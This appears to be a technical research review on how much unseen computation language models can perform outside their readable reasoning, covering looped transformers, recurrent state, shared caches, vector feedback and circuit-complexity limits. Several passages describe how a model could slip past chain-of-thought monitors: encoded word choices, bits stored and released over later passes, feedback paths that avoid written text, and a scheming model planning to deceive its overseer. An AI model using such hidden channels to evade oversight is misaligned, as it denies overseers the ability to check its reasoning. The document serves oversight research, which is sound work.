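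Other definitions of a readable output would make different trade-offs. The simplest is a **limit on bits**: any output counts as readable if it carries little enough information. A written token, with fewer than 20 bits, would pass easily, while one of Gemma 3 1B's main vectors can hold 18,432. Developers could apply such a limit without judging how training affects meaning, but it would sort the hard cases differently:

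| Output passed between steps | Redwood's conditions | Bit limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled written reasoning | Readable | Readable |
| Invented reasoning tokens | Not readable | Readable |
| Blended tokens | Not readable | Not readable |
| Whole blocks of ordinary tokens (LLaDA, Dream) | Readable | Not readable |

The main weakness of a bit limit is its treatment of invented tokens, since a code can be both short and incomprehensible. A model could also get around the limit by computing thousands of bits in one large pass, storing them in its cache and releasing them a few at a time over the following passes. Sheffield and colleagues suggest preventing this by limiting the total bits passed relative to total computation. A bit limit could also be added to their existing conditions to exclude models that write thousands of tokens at once.

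A **legibility requirement** would address garbled reasoning directly. But it would give companies a reason to train models to produce clean-looking English, which could make the reasoning less honest or hide that it had become less honest. Sheffield and colleagues tentatively oppose the requirement for this reason. A company also could not be sure of meeting the requirement until training ended.

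**Paraphrase tests** check whether a model depends on anything in its reasoning beyond the ordinary meaning. Researchers reword the reasoning and see whether the model still performs as well. If the model was using a hidden code in its choice of words, the rewording should destroy it. Researchers have to reword every few steps, because otherwise the model could reason at length in code and then state the result in plain English, and that result would survive the rewording.

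A drop in performance can have harmless causes, such as the loss of hedging words or unfamiliarity with the new style. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe reducing the unfamiliarity by lightly fine-tuning the model on both the original and the reworded reasoning before comparing them. Passing the test is not conclusive either. A model that secretly used "good" to mean "bad" would pass, though Sheffield and colleagues think a model is unlikely to develop such an elaborate code by chance. A model that used hidden reasoning only on rare, high-stakes occasions might also pass.

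## How hidden recurrence lengthens the unseen computation

In an ordinary transformer, internal vectors never move back to a lower layer, so every unseen path of computation ends at the next written token. Some designs pass internal vectors from token to token, around a loop of layers, or from one query to the next. How much this lengthens the unseen path depends mainly on where the vectors re-enter the network.

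Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare designs by their growth laws, which describe how depth increases with the size of the model and its text and ignore constant factors. For the standard transformer the law is

O(L(log T + log D))

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width. Because a circuit adds numbers in pairs, T appears only inside a logarithm, and a longer text adds very little depth. The designs that add the most unseen depth are those that take T out of the logarithm.

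### Layers that carry a running state

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which becomes expensive in long texts. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a running state, a fixed-size block of numbers that a layer updates at every token. This looks like an unseen path as long as the text, since the state after token 1,000 depends on the state after token 999, and so on back to the start. But the update is simple enough for a circuit to avoid the wait. Mamba multiplies each number h in the state by one value and adds another:

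hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The values aₜ and bₜ depend on the layer's input at token t, but not on the state. A circuit can therefore compute them for all tokens at once and then merge neighbouring updates. For example, "halve the number and add 3" followed by "multiply by 0.2 and add 1" gives the same result as "multiply by 0.1 and add 1.6". Each round of merging doubles the number of tokens that one update covers, so a million tokens take 20 rounds.

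Software usually runs Mamba one token at a time when generating text, but a model's circuit depth is the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit. Sheffield and colleagues therefore estimate that Mamba models are only moderately deeper than comparable transformers.

DeltaNets, a related family, store a table of associations in each layer. Before writing a new entry, they partly erase whatever the table held under the same key. This mixes the numbers in the table, so the multiplier aₜ becomes a matrix. Updates still merge in pairs, but each merger now requires multiplying matrices, which adds further sums. With 128-by-128 matrices, a merger takes about 8 steps under Google DeepMind's rules, compared with 2 for Mamba, so merging a million tokens takes about 160 steps per layer instead of 40.

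Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses layers of this kind and has much more depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the model had reached the same depth with more layers. One reason to agree is that most of the added steps merge updates of one fixed form, whereas a new layer can learn to do something new.

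A traditional recurrent neural network applies a non-linear function, such as a ReLU, to its state at every token. Two updates with a ReLU between them do not generally merge into one update of the same form, so the network has to work through the tokens in order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the length of its unseen computation grows as O((L + T) log D). The number of layers, L, and the number of tokens, T, are added because each step of a path goes either up to the next layer or right to the next token. In a 100-layer network reading 1,000 tokens, a path can make at most 1,100 such moves, and with a million tokens the number of layers would barely affect the total.

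### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. Running the whole stack k times makes the forward pass k times as deep. If only some layers loop, the repetition multiplies only their share of the depth.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers take in the text, four form the loop and two produce the output, so r loops amount to 2 + 4r + 2 layer-steps. The researchers varied r at random during training, with an average of about 32, and later ran the model with up to 64. Huginn's eight stored layers therefore give 132 layer-steps at 32 loops and 260 at 64, which are depths of about 10,700 and 21,000 by Redwood's formula. The second figure is higher than the 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues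 give as the maximum for open reasoning models, although Huginn is far smaller than the largest of them.

Later looped models use far fewer loops:

| Model | Stored layers | Loops | Layer-steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie-20B-A2B | 27 | 2 | 54 |

The number of loops is a poor guide to depth. The larger Ouro model, with four loops, is deeper than Huginn with 32, and Loopie is much shallower than Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 94 layers and no loops. The order of the repeats doesn't affect depth. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving to the next, while Ouro runs the whole stack before repeating it, but for a given number of layers and loops, both orders give the same number of layer-steps.

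How much a model gains from extra loops depends on the task. Huginn solved none of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test with one loop and 42% with 32 loops under the more lenient marking, although it could also write out its working. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, it came close to its best score after eight loops. On a set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, but continued improving until about 32 loops when the prompt had 25 or more.

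Loops can also do nothing. In one of Huginn's failed training runs, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop and predicted text equally well with one loop or 32, even though its architecture allowed the same number of layer-steps as before.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports more regular gains in small models with four layers looped up to 12 times. Accuracy rose with every increase in loops, though by less each time, and adding ordinary layers had the same diminishing returns. On simple reasoning tasks, adding depth through loops had 1.19 times the effect of adding it through new layers.

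Larger models have been harder to loop many times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, began training Ouro with eight loops, but the training became unstable, so they cut the number to four. The finished models performed best at four loops and worse at five to eight. Even so, the 1.4B model matched ordinary models of about 4B parameters on most tests. The researchers found that looping made a model much better at combining facts but did not help it store more of them (about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping).

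The other obstacle is the extra training computation. Running a model through N loops multiplies its training computation by about N, and a developer could use that computation to train a larger model instead. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares Loopie with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took as long to train. Loopie fell behind at first but moved ahead after about 600 billion tokens. It did roughly 42% more arithmetic in the same training time, because a model with fewer stored layers needs less memory in training, which let the researchers process bigger batches and use the hardware more efficiently.

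In a separate test on a small model, Gao and colleagues found that the second loop helped most, and later ones helped much less. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, the developers of Nanbeige likewise found that further loops gave small gains while making training slower and less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) offers a training recipe for mixture-of-experts models with more than two loops, but tests it only up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

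These results explain why developers with a fixed training budget choose few loops. They do not show that more loops are useless, and Gao and colleagues say that more may be worthwhile when inference is cheap.

### Feeding vectors back in at the bottom

A loop ends when the model writes its next token. COCONUT, a method from Meta, removes this stopping point: the model takes its final internal vector and uses it directly as the next input, in place of a token. Unseen paths can then go down as well as up and right. If nobody can read the vectors, the growth law is

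O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D))

where T_cot is the number of latent reasoning steps. L and T_cot are multiplied, so 100 layers and 1,000 latent steps allow 100,000 layer-steps, compared with 1,100 for the recurrent network.

The full-bandwidth transformer does something similar while still writing ordinary text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token with the top-layer vector that produced it:

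input = (W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e)

Here h is the top-layer vector, e is the standard vector for the token, and W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights. The function σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two results entry by entry. The token thus controls how strongly each part of the vector comes through.

Wang and colleagues point out that the feedback doesn't increase the total depth of text generation, which is O(TL) with or without it. It can still greatly increase the unseen depth. In an ordinary transformer, the path of T × L layer-steps through a whole response runs through the written tokens. The feedback adds a second path that avoids them, so the longest unseen stretch grows from L to T × L layer-steps. A monitor still sees normal text, but the reasoning no longer has to pass through it.

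The models built so far may use very little of that path. Training on the real feedback would mean processing tokens one at a time, so the researchers approximated it. They ran all positions in parallel up to three times, each time giving every position the vector its left neighbour had produced in the previous run. After three runs, a vector can have influenced positions at most two tokens later through this feedback. They found that more runs barely changed the vectors or the quality of the predictions, so longer chains of feedback seem to have contributed almost nothing on the text they used. Training that rewarded long chains, such as reinforcement learning on hard problems, might change this. The mechanism appears to allow it, since the feedback stayed stable over 1,000 runs.

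Developers also have a stronger financial reason to adopt feedback than to add loops. Each extra loop through the whole stack costs as much as another forward pass, while feedback adds less than 1% to the cost of generating a token. Wang and colleagues trained models with feedback that had a billion parameters, using up to 400 billion tokens. These models matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning.

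### Memory that outlasts a response

Many AI systems keep written notes between conversations, which count as readable and so add no unseen depth. But a system could instead store internal vectors, read them during a later query, process them further and store the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no limit based on L, T and D can then hold, because any number of earlier queries may have contributed to the stored vectors. A limit based on the number of queries is possible, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring. For a model with a depth of 9,300, a chain of 10,000 queries would come to 93 million steps.

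A model can also store information in its own weights. In test-time training, it adjusts its weights repeatedly while working on a single response. Sheffield and colleagues count these adjustments as unseen links because they can carry information from the top layer back to the bottom. They worry less about the simplest version, in which the model only learns to predict the text in front of it, than about versions in which developers have trained the model to make adjustments that will be useful later. They also consider leaving very slow loops, such as those that take one step per day or week, out of the depth count.

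For a model with 100 layers, the main designs compare as follows. The figures count layer-steps, or moves between tokens in the recurrent network, and leave out the logarithmic factors.

| Design | Longest unseen path | With 1,000 tokens or latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L | 100 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 4L | 400 |
| Recurrent network | L + T | 1,100 |
| Top-layer vector fed back at each step | L × T | 100,000 |
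| Vectors stored between queries | No limit from L or T | No limit |

Depth can also understate growth in unseen computation. If several deeply recurrent models switch from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, the longest chain may hardly grow, even though far more computation is hidden. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total arithmetic that a group of models can do without communicating through readable text.

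### When a shared cache leads back down

The figure for looped transformers assumes that each loop has its own entries in the KV cache. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software stores separate keys and values for every layer in every loop, so four loops need four times the cache memory of one.

Geiping and colleagues reused cache space by giving each token a fixed number of slots and starting again from the first slot once all were full. With 16 slots, for example, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Huginn needed no retraining for this because the same weights produce the keys and values in every loop, which makes the entries compatible. Its score on a test of conversation did not fall even with only four slots.

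The saving opens an unseen path from late loops back to early ones. With 32 loops and 16 slots it works like this:

1. The model processes token A. Loop 1 stores its vectors in slot 1.
2. Loop 17 overwrites slot 1 with vectors that have been through 16 more loops.
3. The model moves on to token B. Its loop 1 reads slot 1 and so receives the vectors from A's loop 17.
4. B's loops process this information further, and B's loop 17 stores the result in slot 1.
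5. Loop 1 of token C reads that result, and the cycle continues.

Each token gets at most 32 loops, but the path of unseen computation grows by 16 loops with each token. In Huginn, 16 loops are 64 layer-steps, so the path reaches about 64,000 layer-steps over 1,000 tokens, compared with 132 for one token. None of it has to pass through the written text. With a smaller cache of four slots, loop 1 reads what loop 29 stored for the previous token, so the path grows faster, by 28 loops per token, or about 112,000 layer-steps over 1,000 tokens.

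Sheffield and colleagues, citing an analysis from September 2026, agree that the depth of this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. It grows this way only when the model finishes one token before starting the next, as it does when writing. If software runs all the tokens of a prompt through loop 1 together, then loop 2, and so on, a token's early loops cannot read from the late loops of the tokens before it.

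The direction of sharing also matters, because if every loop read only the vectors that loop 1 had stored, information would still move only upwards and the old limit would hold. Sharing may also make a model worse. When Nanbeige's developers tried it, the cache shrank by half but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate entries.

Geiping and colleagues tested another shortcut that creates a path between tokens. Huginn normally starts its loops for each token from a random vector. When it starts from the previous token's final vector instead, it settles on an answer one or two loops sooner. With 32 loops, this path adds 128 layer-steps per token. It is unclear how much information the path carries from one token to the next, because Huginn's loops tend to follow similar courses wherever they start.

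With a shared cache, the unseen depth over a whole response can be hundreds of times the unseen depth per token, whereas the two are equal in an ordinary transformer. A company could truthfully report 132 layer-steps per token for a model with an unseen path of 64,000 layer-steps. OpenAI did not specify which of the two depths it meant in its statement about the depth of Astra's "computation graph". Redwood's measure applies to the whole response, so it would include the longer path if the company accounted for its actual caching method.

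### Are 32 layers looped twice worse than 64 layers?

If the cache entries stay separate, a model that runs 32 layers twice has essentially the same depth as one with 64 different layers. It is also less flexible, because the 64-layer model could compute exactly the same thing if its second half had the same weights as its first. On this view, looping is just a way to store a deep model in less space, and monitors have no special reason to worry about it. Loopie fits this description well, since it takes 54 layer-steps per token, only an eighth more than the 48 layers of the ordinary model it was compared with.

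The argument is sound for a fixed number of loops, but the loop count is much easier to change than the number of layers. A developer can change a finished model's loop count by altering a setting, but can't add 64 trained layers that way. Going from two loops to four would double the depth of a fully looped model. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues expect for ordinary transformers, the same increase would take three to four years.

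Whether extra loops would help depends on how the developer trained the model. Huginn could use 64 loops because its training had included a wide range of loop counts. By its sampling formula, roughly one training step in 20 used 64 or more. Ouro's later training used four loops throughout, and its performance fell when it ran with more than four. A developer who wanted to be able to add loops later could train the model on a wide range of loop counts, as Huginn's did, and still release it with a low loop count.

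Looping also makes it easier to share a cache. In an ordinary 64-layer transformer, layers 1 and 33 have different weights and produce different kinds of keys and values, so neither layer could simply read the other's entries. In a looped model, they are the same layer. Two models with equal depth per token may therefore differ in how easily someone could extend the unseen path across tokens.

For variable-depth designs, Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure to track. They say it would also be useful to know the greatest depth at which the model could easily run and still perform well.

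## What a depth limit rules out in theory

Complexity theorists have studied for decades which problems need more steps than a given depth limit allows. Some of their results suggest that certain problems have no shallow solution, however much work runs in parallel. These results are the main theoretical reason to expect depth to matter, but they apply only loosely to real models.

### Four classes of problem

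Theorists ask how a circuit has to grow as its input gets longer. For each input length n they allow a separate circuit, whose number of gates may grow only as a polynomial in n. The main classes differ in the gates they permit and in how fast the depth may grow:

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two n-digit binary numbers |
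| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Counting, multiplying, sorting |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Evaluating a logical formula |
| P | The same as NC¹ | Polynomial in n | Working out the output of a given circuit |

"Constant" means that the same depth, say 300, must be enough whether the input has ten bits or ten billion. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. It reads all its inputs in one step, while the two-input gates in Google DeepMind's depth figures need log₂ n rounds to combine n inputs. That is why a transformer's depth in those figures rises slightly with the length of the text but stays constant here.

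P contains every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The hardest of these are called P-complete. A simple, highly parallel procedure can translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Most theorists think no such method exists.

### Rearranging five cups

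Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list of n rearranges them. The problem is to find where every cup ends up. A person would follow the instructions one by one, which takes n sequential steps.

A circuit can also merge neighbouring instructions. "Swap the first two cups" followed by "swap the second and third" has the same effect as "move the first cup to third place and shift the other two left". The circuit can therefore merge the list in pairs, as it can with Mamba's updates. It takes ten rounds to reduce 1,024 instructions to one, and each merger is a small table lookup, so the problem is in NC¹.

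A constant-depth circuit could work out the result of a long list of moves if their order made no difference. For example, to find where a dial with 60 positions ends up after many turns, the circuit only has to count how often each turn occurs. But counting isn't enough to track a row of cups, because swapping the first two and then the second and third leaves them in a different order than making the same swaps in reverse.

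David Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five objects. A constant-depth threshold circuit that tracks five shuffled cups would therefore make TC⁰ equal to NC¹, which most theorists doubt but nobody is known to have disproved. Five is the smallest number for which this holds, and a constant-depth threshold circuit for four cups exists.

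### Why one forward pass is a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than log n, where n is the number of input tokens, and they put a similar limit on the feed-forward networks. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 bits, enough to label every position.

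Each layer can be computed in constant depth. Attention compares positions in parallel and then sums as many as n weighted vectors, and threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so a longer text requires more copies of it but no more depth. A fixed number of layers therefore also has constant depth.

The result depends on how precision grows with the length of the text. Earlier proofs that a transformer can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to precision far beyond anything practical. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit tightens to AC⁰ if the number of bits stays fixed however long the text gets, as it does in real models. Such a transformer cannot tell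 whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of ones, and this result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed transformer can answer the cup problem in a single forward pass for every list of every length. Under similar assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal also rule out exact solutions to systems of linear equations, logical satisfiability and a standard form of AI planning. They add that these limits apply only to "large enough" inputs, and that a transformer might solve short cases easily.

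### What written steps and extra layers add

A model can overcome the depth limit by writing out enough intermediate steps. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, with the width growing only as log n. With a polynomial number of steps, it can therefore solve any problem in P. For the cups, the model can write down the current arrangement after each instruction, so n steps are enough.

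In this theory, a chain of thought adds nothing if the number of written steps grows only as log n, where n is the input length, because the transformer stays in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that a chain of logarithmic length helps little, while one proportional to n helps with inherently sequential problems.

An extra layer can do more than an extra written token because it carries more information. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a transformer whose depth grows as log n can solve the cup problem. The first round of mergers leaves half as many instructions, and the next round needs all of them. A layer has a vector at every position to hold them, but a written token holds only about 17 bits.

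A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops stays in TC⁰, but one whose loop count grows with log n can probably solve problems outside it. Even then, it cannot solve P-complete problems unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution.

The 2025 paper also gives actual layer counts. For lists of up to n instructions, this many layers are enough:

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

With 32 layers, the formula guarantees success on lists of up to 64 instructions. The paper's introduction gives 107, which ignores the rounding. With 80 layers the guarantee extends to 262,144 instructions, and a million need only 85 layers. So a 100-layer transformer could solve this problem, the standard example of one that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve, at any length likely to fit in its context. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them.

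A second construction decides whether a route connects two points in a network. It finds all connections of one step, then two, then four, and so on, using 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points. Thirty-two layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion, according to the paper. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. A million-token context would therefore limit even an 80-layer model to about 100 points.

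Widening the model is a poor substitute for depth in theory, because a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as a polynomial in n. Merrill and Sabharwal checked this by training small transformers to track the 60 "even" rearrangements of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce. They used 100 million sequences and recorded how far along a list each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Two simple formulas fitted the best results:

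- At a width of 512, layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8. Doubling the list takes about five more layers.
- At a depth of six layers, n = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7. Doubling the width adds about seven instructions.

By the first formula, a 24-layer model can track about 313 instructions. A six-layer model would need a width of hundreds of trillions to do the same, if the second formula held far outside the tested widths of 128 to 1,024. This is good evidence that depth matters much more than width for this task. Width may matter more for the many other tasks that depend more on knowledge or parallel work.

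### Planning under uncertainty

The theoretical result closest to strategy concerns Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning when actions have uncertain effects. At each stage the planner is in one of several states and chooses an action. The action brings a reward and leads to each possible next state with a known probability. Solving the process means finding the choices with the highest expected total reward.

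Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is P-complete. It stays P-complete whether the process stops after a set number of stages or goes on forever. The usual method works backwards from the last stage:

value of a state = max over actions (reward + average value of the next state)

Computing the values at each stage requires the values from the next stage. If the outcome of every action were certain, a planner could merge stages in pairs by finding the best two-step routes between states, then the best four-step routes, and so on. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that these deterministic cases can be solved very fast in parallel. When outcomes are uncertain, the best second action depends on where the first one leads, so two stages no longer reduce to a simple table of routes.

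Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. That is reasonable for long, exact plans, but strategy rarely needs those. A plan that looks ten stages ahead takes ten rounds of the calculation, which may well fit in 100 layers. Approximation also reduces the number of rounds needed. If each stage's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, everything after the fiftieth stage can contribute at most about 0.5% of the highest possible total, so 50 rounds give nearly the right values even for a process that never ends.

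A model cannot see what its overseer knows, so deceiving the overseer would probably resemble a different version of the planning problem, in which the planner cannot fully observe the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that version PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly makes it too hard to solve exactly in polynomial time, even for a model that writes out all its reasoning. A scheming model would have to settle for a good enough plan, and these theorems don't show how many steps finding one takes.

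### How well can a shallow circuit do on average?

Most of these theorems concern the worst case, so a circuit that gets even one list in a trillion wrong has failed to solve the cup problem. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask instead how often a shallow circuit can be right. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach.

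If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a constant-depth circuit can do essentially no better than guessing, with accuracy 1/60, on long random lists of the 60 even rearrangements. The proof converts any list into a completely random one whose answer still reveals the answer to the original. It inserts a random rearrangement followed by its reverse between every two instructions, merges each insertion into its neighbours, and adds one more random rearrangement at each end. If a circuit beat guessing on random lists by even a modest margin, running it on many random conversions of the same list and comparing the results would recover the right answer. That would solve the cup problem in constant depth, which is impossible if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

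With all 120 rearrangements, the ceiling on the chance of a correct answer is still 1/60, twice that of a random guess, because a circuit can rule out half of the possible answers by counting the odd rearrangements in the list.

He and colleagues then prove that if someone replaces a model's written reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This holds for any transformer, regardless of its training, and also for a fixed number of latent steps. A private code could carry the necessary content as well as English could, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a monitor can understand the reasoning.

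Researchers tested the theory on small transformers, mostly with four layers, using lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement reached 100% accuracy at every length. When the researchers replaced that text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same models also fell to guessing on the 60-position dial, a task with a ceiling of 100%. They had learned to read the answer from their own text and had no other method, so we can infer little from the drop about what a forward pass could do.

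Models that the researchers trained to answer without writing are a better test. Two-layer models could track about 8 instructions, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. The formula in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* gives 33 layers for that last length, so its layer counts are sufficient but not necessary.

Another experiment shows that training can fail to teach a model something its architecture can compute. Models that wrote down only every second arrangement, or fewer, did no better than guessing. Depth is unlikely to be the cause, because four layers are more than enough to merge two instructions.

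He and colleagues also gave the problem in words to open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full reasoning, the largest got 62% of four-instruction lists and 29% of eight-instruction lists right. Without reasoning, no model scored above 3% at any list length. They did equally badly on the dial, so this failure does not come from the ceiling either. By the layer formula, four instructions need only 13 layers.

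### Step counts in ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, looked for a depth effect in standard tests. The study compared short direct answers with written reasoning for three open models with 28, 32 and 64 layers. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, but by less than 5 points on two tests made up largely of factual questions. For the 64-layer model, the GSM8K results depended strongly on how many calculations a problem needed:

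| Calculations | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems left the overall gap about as large, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. The last row covers only 14 problems. Kurtulush had also predicted that written reasoning would lower scores on the factual tests, but it did not.

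The pattern fits the idea that long chains of calculation are hard for a model to do in a single pass, but it doesn't show where the architectural limit is, because five calculations are far fewer than 64 layers. Written reasoning also gives the model more total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this from the benefit of working in sequence. The study labels the mathematics tests "P-complete", but that term applies only to problems whose inputs can grow without limit, whereas GSM8K problems have two to eight steps.

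### How far the theorems reach

The results about the cups depend on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. He and colleagues listed whether they differ as an open question in September 2026, but it could be settled soon. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP concerns the size of circuits that add and multiply numbers, and it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

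A proof that they differ would remove the assumption but not the larger problem, which is that the theorems don't give a length at which a particular model must fail. The theorems describe what happens as n grows while the model stays the same, and at any single length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid both difficulties on paper. Their result needs no unproved assumption, and it comes with an explicit formula. The task is to apply L functions in sequence, each using the result of the one before, where the prompt contains a table for every function. A transformer with L layers cannot do this for every prompt if

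H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads in each layer, d is the size of each head's vectors, p is the number of bits per value and n is the length of the prompt. Even a small model can do the task easily with one more layer or L written steps.

A typical model with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit values has H · d · p = 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536. For a prompt of a million tokens and a model with only one layer, the right-hand side is 1,000,000^(1/16), or about 2.4. This is far smaller than 65,536, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Adding layers lowers the right-hand side further, to about 1.06 with two layers.

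If this model had a single layer, the prompt would need 65,536¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷, for the theorem to apply. With 32 layers, the required number of tokens would have more than 10³⁹ digits. Kurtulush does the same calculation for the three models in the benchmark study and treats the bound as motivation for the experiments, not as a prediction.

A sharper bound may need a different kind of proof. *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?* (Wang, 2026) studies a similar task, in which a model follows a chain of k pointers while its cache keeps only s tokens per layer. The paper considers proofs that count how many different results a model must distinguish at each stage. For a model with the same 32 heads, head size of 128 and 16-bit values, no such proof can show that the task needs more than about k/s layers, or a single layer if the cache holds at least k tokens.

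## Parallel search and superposition

A treasure hunt has to be followed one clue at a time only while nobody knows where the later clues are. Suppose the treasure is 64 clues away and a helper stands at every hiding place from the start. Each helper reads the clue there and learns where the next place is. Then, in each round of phone calls, every helper calls the person at the furthest place they know of and asks for the furthest place that person knows of. After one round everyone knows the place two clues ahead, after two rounds four, and after six rounds 64, so the helper at the start finds the treasure in 6 rounds instead of 64 steps.

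This method, which computer scientists call pointer doubling, saves time by doing more work. With 1,000 hiding places, the helpers make 6,000 calls, while a person walking the route reads only 64 clues. A transformer can do this extra work because it holds a vector at every token and updates all of them in every layer. If the clues are all in the prompt, the vectors at their tokens can act as the helpers.

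### What doubling requires

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that transformers can use doubling on a task made of "hops" through a string of letters, such as "baebcabebdea". The model takes the last letter, "a", finds the previous "a" and moves to the letter after it, which is "b". That is one hop. From this "b" it finds the previous "b" and moves to the letter after that, so the answer for two hops is "c". Each hop starts where the last one ended, yet k hops need only

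L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the half-brackets mean "rounded down". Eight layers are enough for 64 hops, and 11 for 1,000. The proof lets each layer compute any function of the vector at a single position, so a real layer may manage less.

Small trained models came close to the formula. Models with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the steps in the proof. Doing much better is probably impossible, because a well-known conjecture about parallel computing implies that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log k unless the model is very wide.

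Doubling works only if layers can attend to any part of the text. Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent networks need k layers for k hops unless their running state is very large. This applies to Mamba too, even though its circuit depth is modest. Transformers that restrict attention mostly to nearby tokens face a similar limit. In Gemma 3 1B, for example, only the four global layers can attend to more distant tokens.

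The earlier tokens must also still be in the KV cache, and some software discards part of the cache to save memory. Wang shows that if each layer can read only s tokens, k hops take at least about k/s layers, or about 100 layers for 1,000 hops with ten readable tokens. If the software keeps half of a very long text, chosen without regard to the pointers, the chance that six rounds of doubling all find the tokens they need is at most about 1.6%, but it can be 50% if the choice of tokens follows the chain.

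Written reasoning gets no such speed-up in the shallowest models. A one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops, unless it is very wide. A monitor could therefore see a long trace from a very shallow model on a task that a model with a few more layers does without writing out its reasoning.

### Shortcuts through longer calculations

The same trick works on many tasks besides following pointers, including simulating finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read inputs one by one and change state by fixed rules. A row of five shuffled cups is one example, with 120 states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that merging instructions in pairs works for any such machine, so the number of layers need only grow in proportion to log T for T inputs.

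Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than there are inputs. Some shortcuts need no extra layers as the input gets longer. For example, one layer can compute whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of its switch by counting the presses, as with the 60-position dial.

In a less obvious case, a slightly modified transformer needs only two layers to find where a robot in a corridor ends up after a list of left and right moves. The robot stays put if a wall is in the way, so the effect of each move depends on where the robot is. The transformer avoids tracking every step by computing in parallel when the robot last touched a wall. The moves since then give its position.

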